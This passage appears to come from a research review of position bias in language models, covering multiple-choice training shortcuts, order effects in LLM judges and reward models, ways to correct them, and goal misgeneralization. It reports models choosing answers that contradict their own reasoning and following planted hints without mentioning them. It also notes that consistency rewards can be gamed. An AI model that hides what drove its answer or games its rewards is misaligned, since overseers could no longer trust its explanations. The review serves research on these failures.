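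When each of three shortcuts worked on every training question, BERT and a related model learned to use the answer's position more readily than to match words or the type of answer. Position seems to be easy to learn, at least for models that answer by selecting part of the text.

### An accidental preference for A and B

A training set can also create a position preference when the correct answer is equally likely to be in any of the available positions. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on questions with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 options. They tested the models on ten-option questions with the correct answers spread evenly from A to J. Models trained on two-option questions chose A and B too often, those trained on ten-option questions chose the letters almost evenly, and the original models fell in between.

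With two options, the letters C to J never appeared, so every rewarded answer was A or B. That may have made the models more likely to choose A or B in general. They could equally have learned to favour the first two positions, since the letters were always in order.

On the ten-option test, Llama scored 52.4% after training on two options and 58.6% after training on ten. Much of the gap could come from better training rather than the letters, because a guess on a two-option question earns reward half the time. Guo and colleagues had Llama write eight more wrong options for each two-option question and trained on the longer lists, which raised the score to 56.1%. The longer lists change both the range of letters and the difficulty of the questions, so we can't tell from this result how much the preference for A and B lowered the score.

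### Examples in the prompt

A model can also pick up a position pattern from a prompt, without any change to its weights. Mishra and colleagues recount that in 2023, Turpin and colleagues began prompts with a few solved examples whose answer was always A, and accuracy on new questions fell by up to 36%.

This failure differs from the one in the juice-box case. Turpin's models produced bad reasoning that agreed with the letter they chose. After position-confounded training, models often reasoned correctly but chose a letter that disagreed with their reasoning. Someone reading the reasoning would notice that mismatch but could easily miss the failure in Turpin's models.

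Newer models seem much less sensitive to such patterns. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of American medical licensing exams. Each prompt began with three examples whose answer was B. When the correct answer to the new question was not B, the models chose B only 1–2% of the time. Their accuracy was 1 to 10 points higher than with ordinary examples.

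When the prompt included a written hint that a wrong option was correct, the same models chose that option 74–85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half the cases.

Afolabi and colleagues suggest that the models have become more robust or that the questions were fairly easy for them. The models scored 86–92% without any cue, so they were probably seldom unsure enough for a weak pattern to change their answers. Three examples are also far less evidence than 1,266 training questions with a reward for each correct answer. A model that resists a pattern in its prompt may therefore still learn the same pattern in training.

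### Letter preferences passed on through unrelated data

A model can even acquire a letter preference from data that contain no multiple-choice questions, through a process called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes the usual set-up. An instruction gives a teacher model a preference, such as liking a certain animal. The teacher then completes unrelated prompts, such as a number sequence that starts with 998, 799 and 388. A student model trained on these completions can come to share the preference, even though the preference never appears in the data.

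*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested whether a preference for an answer letter spreads in the same way. It reports transfer in seven of eight models, with shifts towards the preferred letter ranging from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. Even the largest shift is much smaller than the 66-point rise that position-confounded training produced in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

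There are two main explanations of how such preferences pass from teacher to student. One is token entanglement, in which raising the probability of one token also raises that of certain others, so a teacher that favours a letter might also favour particular numbers. The other concerns divergence tokens, the points in the data where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that entanglement is not the whole cause, because preferences still spread after researchers removed the entangled tokens from the data.

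The letter experiment gave some support to both. In Qwen2.5-7B, leaving the divergence tokens out of training reduced the shift to a quarter of its size, which was too small to distinguish from noise. Entanglement predicted which letters transferred most strongly. This hints that the student learned to prefer a letter rather than a position in the list, because entanglement is a relation between tokens and a position has no token of its own. The preference also corresponded to a direction in the network's late layers, where Li and Gao found the vectors that promote A in GPT-2.

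*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* found that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppress subliminal learning, and *Subliminal Steering* found meaningful transfer from instructed teachers in only one of four models. Subliminal learning is probably a minor source of letter preferences in practice. But a preference for A does not establish that A was ever the rewarded answer in a model's own training, because a student can inherit the preference from its teacher without the coincidence of place and reward that produces a location proxy.

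The result for Microsoft's Phi-3-medium complicates testing for inherited preferences. The student had acquired a clear internal representation of the preference, which the researchers could manipulate. But it did not choose the preferred letter more often, so a permutation test on its answers would not have detected the preference.

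## Position preferences in models that judge and compare

Developers often use a language model as a judge that reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. They use these verdicts to rank models on leaderboards and to provide rewards for training other models. A judge can favour an answer because of its position, as a model can when answering a multiple-choice question.

With two items, the permutation test becomes a swap test, in which the judge compares the same pair in both orders. A judge that chooses by content picks the same item both times, while one that chooses by position picks the same place and therefore a different item.

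Judging prompts usually label the first item A and the second B, even after the items are swapped, so swapping them can't separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. The order effect, which is how much an item's position changes the judge's choice, includes both.

### Quality gap plus order effect

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use a formula that adds an order effect to a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

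P(judge picks the first item) = 1 / (1 + e^−(g + b))

Here g is the quality gap, or how much better the judge rates the first item's content than the second's. The order effect b is positive if the judge favours the first position and negative if it favours the second. The sum g + b is the log-odds of picking the first item. This is the two-option case of PriDe's product of prior and belief, written in logarithms.

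With an order effect of 1, the better item wins this often:

| Quality gap | Better item first | Better item second | Average of the two | With no order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 38% | 60% | 62% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 84% | 88% |

The better item usually wins from either place when the gap is 2, but it usually loses from second place when the gap is 0.5.

Judging a pair in both orders is enough to separate the gap from the order effect. In the first row, the better item's log-odds are 1.5 when it comes first and −0.5 when it comes second. The gap is half their sum, 0.5, and the order effect is half their difference, 1. The first order alone would not be enough, because an unbiased judge and a gap of 1.5 would also give log-odds of 1.5.

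Most judges give a verdict, not a probability, and verdicts also vary by chance. Suppose that the gap is 0.5, the order effect is 1, and the two verdicts in a swap test are independent. The possible results are then:

- the better item twice, 31%;
- the worse item twice, 11%;
- the first place twice, 51%;
- the second place twice, 7%.

The verdict changes in 58% of swap tests, but an unbiased judge would change its verdict in 47% of them at the same gap, so the number of changes is a poor measure of the order effect. The direction of the changes is more useful. Under this model, the judge is e^(2b) times as likely to choose the first-placed answer in both orders as the second-placed answer in both, whatever the gap. When b is 1, this ratio is about 7.4 to 1.

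### The favoured side differs between judges and tasks

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models to compare a pair of good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of the 29 questions (p = 0.024). GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is consistent with chance.

Position may not fully explain the GPT-4o-mini result. The paper counts wins for response A, which it describes as the response in the first position, with the order randomized between trials. But it also attributes response A to GPT-4o-mini and response B to the larger GPT-4o. If A referred to one model's answer rather than a position, GPT-4o-mini may have been favouring its own writing, a possibility that Yagubyan raises.

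*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite position preference in GPT-4o-mini. The researchers showed three judges pairs of summaries from SummEval, a dataset of human ratings of summaries, with each pair in both orders. The judges could answer only A, B or C, where C meant a tie. The researchers then used their statistical method to estimate an order effect for each judge. The table doubles these estimates to match the scale of the formula above and adds a rough check from the ratio of swap results.

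| Judge | Estimated order effect | First place twice | Second place twice | Order effect from the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.70 | 1 | 794 | −3.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.14 | 27 | 273 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.22 | 38 | 68 | −0.3 |

The two estimates agree well for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek. For Haiku, the ratio depends on a single case, so it is very imprecise. If two summaries were equally good and the judge didn't call a tie, the estimates imply that Haiku would pick the first one about 1% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 24% and DeepSeek 45%. The uncertainty range for DeepSeek included zero, which would mean no position preference.

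These two studies used different tasks, prompts and temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). Any of these differences, or a preference for its own answers, might explain why GPT-4o-mini seemed to favour opposite sides. Whatever the cause, it isn't safe to correct a judge's results on one task using an order effect measured on another.

### Order can change the reasoning too

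The SummEval judges had to reply with a single letter, but Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested models that could reason at length before answering. They took experiment designs from published machine learning papers and made a second version of each with one methodological flaw. The designs had a median length of about 1,050 words, and the median edit changed 2% of the text. Models had to pick the sounder design in each of 1,858 pairs, shown in both orders.

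A judge that always picked the first design would be right in 50% of presentations, but never in both orders of the same pair. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of presentations and in both orders for only 43% of pairs. The strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, were right in 86–88% of presentations and in both orders for 78–79% of pairs.

When a model was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the sound design first. In these cases the model also picked the flawed design when that came first, which shows a preference for the first position. Such cases are probably more common here than in ordinary judging, because the researchers had removed pairs that a panel of models solved in both orders.

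Opus 4.6 was right in exactly one order on 871 pairs, or 47%. Lucky guesses don't fully explain this lean. Another model checked Opus's reasoning in the order it got right and found that Opus had identified the planted flaw in 92% of these cases. Opus still chose the flawed design when the order was reversed. In one example, a model criticized the flawed design for leaving certain failures out of a win rate, then praised the same omission when the designs swapped places.

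Even when models chose correctly in both orders, several reported less confidence and wrote longer reasoning when the sound design came second. The pattern was strongest in the Opus models, visible in GPT-5.5, and much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Gemini reported high confidence on every pair. Several models wrote longer reasoning in that order even on pairs where their confidence stayed the same, so Ebadian and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the drop in confidence.

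Order seems to affect how the judge weighs the flaw. These results don't fit a judge that evaluates both designs in the same way and then favours one letter. Ebadian and colleagues suggest that reading the flawed design first may distort the model's view of the sound one. Alternatively, the model may treat whichever design it reads first as the standard, so that a departure from it looks like a mistake. Asking which design is flawed, instead of which is sounder, would help to test whether the model simply prefers to name the first design. If so, it would call the first design flawed more often.

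### Reward models

A reward model scores a single response to a request. Developers train it on people's choices between responses, then use its scores as rewards when they train a language model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Because the reward model scores each response separately, the responses have no order, but the request may contain a list of options.

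In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on four-option questions. For each question, they put the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn and checked whether the reward model gave it the highest score. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions for maths word problems and for MMLU. This measure is much like RStd. The "after" columns show the results of removing position information, as explained below.

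| Reward model | Maths, before | Maths, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 | 4.3 | 15.0 | 7.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 | 16.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 | 7.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option, while the other four reward models favoured the first option over the last. DeBERTa reads text in both directions, whereas the others have a causal mask, which tends to favour early text. But DeBERTa is also older, much weaker and trained on different data, so this comparison can't show why its preference was reversed.

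The preference remained when the options had no letters. Fein and colleagues listed the options in an ordinary sentence and compared accuracy with the correct answer first and last. On maths questions, the gap was 37.2 percentage points for DeBERTa, 24.3 for Skywork-Llama-8B and between 4.4 and 18.2 for the other three. On MMLU, the four newer models had gaps of 1.8 to 3.3 points. A reward model that is clearly biased on one subject can therefore be nearly neutral on another.

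To reduce the bias, Fein and colleagues edited the vector from which the reward model computes its score. They averaged this vector over responses that chose the option at a given position, subtracted the average for responses that chose another position, and scaled the difference to length 1. This gave a direction p associated with that position. They then removed the part of each new vector h that lay along the directions:

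h′ = h − Σ (p_k · h) p_k

The sum is over the position directions, which are first made perpendicular to one another. The edit needs no retraining, and it lowered average accuracy on a general test of reward models only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The repair removed most of DeBERTa's bias on maths but did little for several other models. In the sentence format, it cut Skywork-Llama-8B's maths gap from 24.3 to 19.1 points and raised Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's MMLU gap from 3.3 to 5.5. Its effect may be limited because the edit comes at the very end of the network. If position has already affected how earlier layers assess an answer, removing the position signal afterwards can't undo that.

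### Why a majority vote can end in a tie

A common remedy for a judge's order effect is to run the comparison in both orders and accept a winner only if the verdicts agree. This keeps a pure preference for one position from deciding the winner, but it can discard information the judge has about the items.

With the same gap of 0.5 and order effect of 1, the better item has log-odds of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 when it comes first and 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 when it comes second. A judge that always gives its most likely verdict picks whichever item comes first both times, so each item gets one vote and the result is a tie. The same happens for every pair in which the order effect is larger than the gap, so a tie does not mean that the judge rated the items equally.

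Running each order many times and taking the majority verdict in each makes a tie more likely. In a single swap test, chance variation would give the better item both verdicts 31% of the time. With enough runs, the majority in each order will almost certainly favor the item in first place, so the result will almost certainly be a tie. Repetition removes random variation but leaves the order effect. Yagubyan found that a majority of 11 runs matched the verdict of all 50 runs with 95% probability on average, but this measures only how stable a verdict is.

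Counting all the individual votes works better. In 100 runs per order, the better item would get about 82 votes when shown first and 38 when shown second, or 120 out of 200. But with an order effect as strong as Haiku's estimate of 4.7 and a gap of 1, it would get only about 51% of the votes, so identifying the better item could take hundreds of runs.

### Averaging and modelling the order effect

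Averaging the probabilities from both orders gives the right winner under this model but distorts the size of its lead. Suppose X is better than Y by 1 in log-odds and Y is better than Z by 1, so X is better than Z by 2. With an order effect of 1, the averaged probabilities correspond to log-odds of 0.80, 0.80 and 1.67. The first two add up to 1.60 rather than 1.67, so no single set of scores for X, Y and Z fits all three comparisons exactly. The mismatch grows with the order effect.

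Cai and colleagues therefore estimate the order effect together with the scores, which doesn't require showing the judge every pair in both orders. Suppose that a judge sees X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. The score gaps are 1, 1 and −2, which cancel, so adding the three log-odds leaves three times the order effect. The method fails if one reference answer always comes first and the judge never compares the others with one another, because a preference for first place then can't be distinguished from a better reference answer.

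To test their method, Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 language models, showing each pair in both orders. They then took five order-sensitive judges, kept only 5% of the comparisons in the reverse order, and measured how well the scores predicted held-out human preferences. Pooling the verdicts without regard to order gave markedly worse predictions than it did when the orders were balanced. The versions of the method that estimated an order effect remained stable, even after the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose by position alone.

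The formula assumes that each judge's order effect is the same for all pairs, but the results on reward models and research designs make this doubtful. In a simulation, Cai and colleagues let the effect vary between pairs, with a standard deviation of up to 1. The rank correlation between estimated and true scores fell from about 0.97 to 0.93. That was still better than the 0.89 from a limited set of human comparisons alone, so treating the effect as constant can be a useful approximation.

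Zhang and colleagues found a smaller benefit on SummEval, where including GPT-4o-mini's order effect raised the typical probability that their model gave to held-out judgments by about 14%. Removing the order effect doesn't make a judge's choices match people's, since the judge may assess quality differently.

Scoring each item alone avoids order effects but can reduce accuracy. Ebadian and colleagues had models rate single research designs from 0 to 100 and checked whether the sound version got the higher average score. On 1,000 pairs, every model was 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate than when it compared the two designs directly. Accuracy fell least for Opus 4.6, which had the strongest order effect. Direct comparison helps a judge notice small differences, and for most judges this benefit seems to outweigh the harm from order effects.

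### Rewarding consistent verdicts

The remedies described so far do not change the judge itself, but Cai and colleagues also cite projects that train judges to be less biased. One way is to show the judge each pair of items in both orders during training and reward it for choosing the same item both times.

Consistency when the answers are swapped is a poor target on its own, because a judge can achieve it by always picking the longer answer or always declaring a tie. Where the right verdict is known, the reward can instead require the judge to be correct in both orders. Always picking the first answer then earns nothing, whereas it would earn half the maximum if each order were rewarded separately. Random guessing earns the reward 25% of the time, and a judge that reliably recognizes the better answer earns it every time.

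A strong order effect could make this stricter reward hard to learn from. With a gap of 1 and an order effect of 4.7, the judge would be right in both orders only about 2.4% of the time. A GRPO group of eight attempts would then contain at least one success about 18% of the time. The other groups would get no reward, so training would have nothing to reinforce. Giving partial credit for each order judged correctly would provide a signal more often, but it would also reward the position preference.

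### Can a judge teach position to another model?

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) names position bias as a weakness of training on feedback from AI judges. Fein and colleagues argue that models could learn position biases from the reward models used to train them, but they did not examine this. Neither work provides evidence that a trained model inherits its judge's position preference.

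A model trained with rewards from a pairwise judge does not automatically inherit the judge's position preference. If the two answers come in random order, the preference mostly adds noise to the reward. If the trained model's answer always comes first and a fixed reference answer second, every answer from the model gets the same boost in its log-odds of winning. Neither setup rewards the model for choosing the option at a particular position in a list.

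A biased reward model is a more plausible source of a position preference. If it gives higher scores to responses that choose the first option in the question, it rewards that choice whatever the option says. Mishra and colleagues showed that models can learn to choose A when A always earns the reward. A reward model with only a partial bias towards the first option would provide a much weaker incentive, and its preference for correct answers would often counteract that incentive.

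To test directly whether a language model's preference for early options comes from the reward model, researchers could train two copies of the language model on questions with shuffled answers. The original reward model would score one copy, and the same reward model with the position directions removed would score the other. If only the first copy came to favour early options, the preference would have come from the reward model.

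## When content overrides position

A position preference can act as a tie-breaker, which matters only when the model can't reliably identify the right answer, or as an override, which decides the answer even when the model can identify the right one. The maze agent showed an override when it went to the corner even though the cheese was in plain view elsewhere. The models that Mishra and colleagues trained with every correct answer at A did too, since they often worked out the right answer and then chose A anyway.

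As with judges, a preference for a position can lead a model away from the right answer only when it is stronger than the model's preference for that answer's content. A preference that acts as a tie-breaker does this only on close questions, while one that overrides content does it even on easy ones. To tell the two apart, researchers have to check whether the model was unsure on the questions where reordering the options changes its answer.

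### Answers change most when the options are close

*Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025) varied the uncertainty directly. It tested five models on 7,609 questions in Italian, each with two answers shown in both orders. In the easiest version, the model saw a passage containing the correct answer. The second version left out the passage. In the hardest version, neither answer had anything to do with the question.

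Position bias was nearly absent in the easiest version and grew steeply with uncertainty. The easiest version is the most informative about whether position overrides content, because an override would have shown up there, whereas the hardest version had no right answer to override.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* looked for the same pattern within ordinary benchmarks. For each model and benchmark, it compared questions whose answer changed under rotation with questions whose answer stayed the same. In a typical case, if one question of each type is picked at random, there is an 85% chance that the model's top two options were closer in probability on the one whose answer changed. The pattern held even among questions that the model got wrong in every order, so it does not just reflect accuracy. A model with a strong override would instead be confident of A in every rotation, even though that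 meant choosing different content each time.

The pattern also appears in choices with no correct answer. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. Changing an option's position could change how much a model valued it. But the models still rejected clearly worse options, and the order affected their choices only when they were nearly indifferent.

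Another approach is to degrade a model's knowledge. *Bits or permutations?* did this by storing the weights of Qwen3-0.6B in 4 bits instead of 16, which cut its accuracy from 49.4% to 35.1%. On a question about what would be most useful at home during a power failure, the 16-bit model chose flashlights and extra batteries in all four rotations, while the 4-bit model chose A in all four. Averaged over the rotations, the 4-bit model still gave flashlights the highest probability, 38% against 24% for the runner-up. It still had some preference for the right content, but its preference for A was stronger.

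The researchers selected that question to illustrate the effect. Across all questions, the imbalance between slots rose from 0.15 to 0.53, where 0 means an even spread and 0.75 means always choosing the same slot. The damage probably changed the position preference as well as the model's knowledge. When the researchers instead added random noise of similar strength to the weights, the imbalance was 0.15 in one trial and 0.37 in another, although accuracy fell substantially in both.

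### What near-perfect scores can hide

If position is mostly a tie-breaker, a model that is nearly always sure of the answer should hardly be affected by the order. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, on the admission test for American law schools. The larger of two question sets had 1,037 questions with five options each. Every model answered them in the original order and in one shuffled order. These are the results for five of the models:

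| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled order | Right only in original order | Right only in shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 14 | 11 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 | 32 |
| R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 | 158 |
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 130 | 129 |

In the six larger models, between 0.5% and 6.2% of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. In the two small models, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, 25–30% did. Ku attributes the changes in the small models to chance, because gains and losses were about equal. Repeated runs support this. When Ku asked the small models each question five times without changing the order, one gave the same answer every time on only 35% of questions and the other on only 45%.

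Equal accuracy in the two orders does not rule out a position preference. A model that always answers A scores 20% in both orders if the correct answers are spread evenly over five letters in each. The better evidence against a preference is that no model's choice of letters differed significantly from an even spread.

Even that test can miss a small preference. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asked models to choose among five courses of action, listed in random order, in nuclear scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, Claude chose the first option 22.1% of the time and the second 18.8%, compared with 20% for an even spread. Over 29,580 answers, an imbalance this large is very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 10⁻¹⁸). Over only 1,037 answers, the same percentages would give a p-value of about 0.5.

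High accuracy also makes a preference harder to see. Suppose that a model adds 1 to the log-odds of whatever is at A in a four-option question, and that the right content leads each wrong one by g. Its accuracy would then be:

| Content gap g | Correct answer at A | Correct answer elsewhere | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5% | 17.5% | 30.0 points |
| 2 | 87.0% | 61.0% | 26.0 points |
| 4 | 98.0% | 92.0% | 6.0 points |
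| 6 | 99.7% | 98.8% | 0.9 points |

The preference for A is equally strong in every row, but its effect on accuracy almost disappears as the content gap grows. The effect could reappear on harder questions.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* gives an exact limit on how often rotating the options can change a model's answer. If the answer to a question changes, the model must be wrong in at least one rotation. With K options, the share of questions whose answer changes therefore can't exceed K × (1 − accuracy), where accuracy is averaged over all rotations. A model that is 98% accurate on four-option questions can change its answer on at most 8% of them.

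A model that often chose A when it knew another answer was correct could not score 98% on a test whose correct answers are spread evenly across positions. The LSAT scores therefore rule out a strong tendency for position to override knowledge in the larger models on these questions. Position could still decide between answers that a model rates about equally.

*Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) measured where this masking sets in by testing GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 on questions from five MMLU subjects, with the options in every possible order. The test detected position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. The strongest models score above that range on standard MMLU questions, and Tamba concludes that a null result there doesn't show a model is unbiased, because the bias can't be measured at that accuracy.

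Tamba attributes the lower limit to a general processing load that obscures differences between subjects, so it should not be read as evidence that the preference fades when a model knows very little. In *Bits or permutations?*, Qwen3-0.6B chose most unevenly among the answer slots, at 0.62, when 3-bit storage had reduced it to guessing.

### Strong models still change their answers

Earlier models could be highly accurate and still be sensitive to the order of the answers. Megagon Labs' *Order Matters* reported that GPT-4 scored above 90% in one test but still had a sensitivity gap of 13.1%, the difference between its scores under the most and least favourable orders.

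Newer models change their answers too, at least when neighbouring options are hard to tell apart. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, had ten frontier models rate the sentiment of 200 sentences from film reviews on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). They then reversed the scale in the instructions and the 25 solved examples, and checked whether each sentence still received the same label, such as "very negative".

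With the models set to choose the most probable token, reversing the scale changed between 8.5% and 19.5% of ratings. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate. To see how much of this was chance, Wang and colleagues turned on random sampling and compared the reversal with a repeat of the same prompt. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Same prompt twice | Scale reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 10.5% |
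| GPT-5.4 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.5% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13.0% | 14.5% |

In six of the ten models, reversing the scale changed significantly more ratings than repeating the prompt did. In the other four, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, the difference could be due to chance.

These changes may not come from a preference for a position. In everyday ratings, 5 usually means good, so a model might sometimes use that meaning even when the scale defines 5 as very negative. The reversal changes the meanings but keeps the numbers in place, so it can't distinguish this habit from a preference for a number or a place in the list. In another experiment, less explicit instructions raised the rate of changes by 48.8 points while accuracy fell by only 3.7. This is consistent with models relying on the usual meaning of the numbers when the prompt leaves the scale unclear.

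The results are still consistent with position acting as a tie-breaker, because "negative" and "very negative" often fit about equally well. How close the options are can matter more than which model is choosing. GPT-5.4 was the most stable of the ten models here, but it was the least stable in a benchmark by LechMazur (2026) that compared lightly edited versions of the same story, where it reversed its verdict on 66% of decisive pairs.

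### Does longer reasoning strengthen the preference?

Reasoning might weaken a position preference that acts as a tie-breaker, by making the model surer of the content. Li and colleagues found that reasoning made accuracy on long prompts depend less on where the answer was. The results on multiple-choice questions are less encouraging.

*More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, two small models distilled from it, and two base models prompted to reason step by step. In 12 of 13 combinations of model and benchmark, questions with longer reasoning showed more position bias, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.41. The full-size DeepSeek-R1 had very little bias overall (a score of 0.019), but it scored 0.071 on the quarter of questions with the longest reasoning.

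This may not conflict with Ku's finding of no overall letter preference in small models distilled from R1, because *More Thinking, More Bias* scored each question separately. Preferences for different positions on different questions would raise those scores but cancel out in Ku's totals. Random variation could also raise the score for a single question, particularly a hard one where the answer is unstable.

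Difficulty could explain the correlation even if length has no effect. A hard question makes a model reason for longer and also lowers its confidence in the content, which gives a tie-breaker such as position more influence. Controlling for accuracy only partly addresses this, because a model can answer two questions correctly but with much lower confidence on one of them.

The researchers therefore also cut the reasoning off at different points and had the model continue. In the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the share of continuations that shifted to an option in the preferred position rose from 16% for early cuts to 32% for late ones. They consider this causal evidence that longer reasoning increases the bias. However, they grouped the cuts by absolute position in the reasoning, and late cuts come only from long reasoning. Unless cuts are compared within the same piece of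 reasoning, the late group will contain more of the hard questions.

When models answered directly, their position bias did not correlate with reasoning length, which is evidence against difficulty as the full explanation. If hard questions were the only cause, direct answers to them should also have been more biased. The comparison is not exact, though, because the direct answers came from different models.

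An early preference could also cause longer reasoning, rather than the reverse. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers that models gave immediately with the answers they reached by reasoning. When the two differed more, the reasoning was at least 21% longer. If a model's first guess comes from a position preference, the conflict between that guess and the content could lengthen its reasoning, and the model might sometimes return to the guess at the end. Bias and reasoning length would then be correlated even if the extra reasoning didn't increase the bias.

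*Value Leakage* (2026) found the opposite correlation for a different bias, in which a model's values influence its numerical estimates. In most models, longer reasoning went with less bias. But the models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the disfavoured side of a threshold, so the study warns against concluding that longer reasoning prevents the bias.

In a better test, the experimenter sets the amount of reasoning. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) gave models from four families limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 thinking tokens on the same questions about cognitive biases, and recorded how many tokens they used. No model's bias reliably declined as it reasoned for longer. The same design could test position bias by presenting every question with its answers in every order at each limit. If length itself causes position bias, the bias should grow with the limit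 even on the same question.

Buchanan and Foster compared the same four small models with and without reasoning on choices between investments. They estimated how much the order of the options affected the choice. The sign of each estimate shows which side the model favoured.

| Model family | Order effect without reasoning | Order effect with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.172 | 2.628 |
| Ministral | 0.384 | 1.520 |
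| Gemma | 0.717 | 2.134 |
| Qwen | 0.305 | −1.141 |

Difficulty can't explain these changes if the models faced the same choices in both conditions. But the order effect can grow without position gaining influence relative to content. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) studied social bias with pairs of prompts and found that thinking mainly made models more confident in whichever answer they were already moving towards. If reasoning multiplies the influence of content and position equally, the order effect grows but the model's most likely choice stays the same.

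For example, suppose the better investment has an advantage of 0.5 in log-odds, and being listed first adds 0.2 to either option. The model then chooses the better investment 67% of the time when it is listed first and 57% when it is listed second. If reasoning multiplies both effects by five, the order effect rises from 0.2 to 1, but the model chooses the better investment 97% and 82% of the time. To show that position gained influence relative to content, a study would have to find that the order effect grew by a larger factor than the effects of risk and return.

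Greater confidence alone can't explain the Qwen result, because it would strengthen the model's existing preference rather than reverse it. In that model, reasoning seems to have replaced one order effect with another. *More Thinking, More Bias* reached a similar conclusion about multiple-choice questions, where the bias followed different patterns in direct answers and in answers with reasoning. A permutation test on a model's direct answers may therefore not predict which position it will favour when it reasons.

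## Whether a position preference is a goal

It is natural to say that the mouse in the maze wants to reach the corner. Whether we can also say that a language model wants A when it keeps choosing A depends on what counts as a goal. Langosco and colleagues use a statistical definition adapted from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018).

### Agents and devices

There are two ways to describe what a system does. A device description gives a fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system acts more or less optimally to reach it. Both can describe any system, so Orseau and colleagues ask which one predicts its behaviour better. If both are equally plausible beforehand, the probability that a system with trajectory τ is an agent is

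P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

Here p_agt(τ) is the probability of the trajectory averaged over a set of possible goals, and p_dev(τ) is its probability averaged over a set of possible rules. Langosco and colleagues define a policy as showing goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in new conditions and p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average.

They checked the definition on a 20 × 20 grid, using trajectories they had scripted to imitate different kinds of success and failure. The table gives negative log-likelihoods, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

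| Trajectory | Agent model | Device model | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, reached | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, old place reached | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, memorized path lost | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, new place reached | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The gap of 15.9 for the trajectory to the old goal means that the agent model assigned that trajectory about 8 million times the probability that the device model did. In the memorized-path case, the device model assigned the slightly higher probability, but neither model predicted the trajectory well, because the system wandered at random unless it crossed the path it had memorized.

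These results depend on which rules the device model includes. The devices could respond only to their last move and the kind of square in front of them, while the agents could use their coordinates. A device with a separate instruction for every square could also reach the old goal from anywhere, but its rule would be much longer. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that sensible prior probabilities for goals are hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable as environments get larger.

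The test can also show that a system that seems to have a goal is better described as a device. Orseau and colleagues scripted a system to follow the walls of a grid, which made it look as if its goal was to avoid walls. The device model, which includes rules such as "turn when there is a wall in front", predicted its path much better than the goal-based model, scoring 20.1 against 45.6 (lower is better).

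### A model that always picks A

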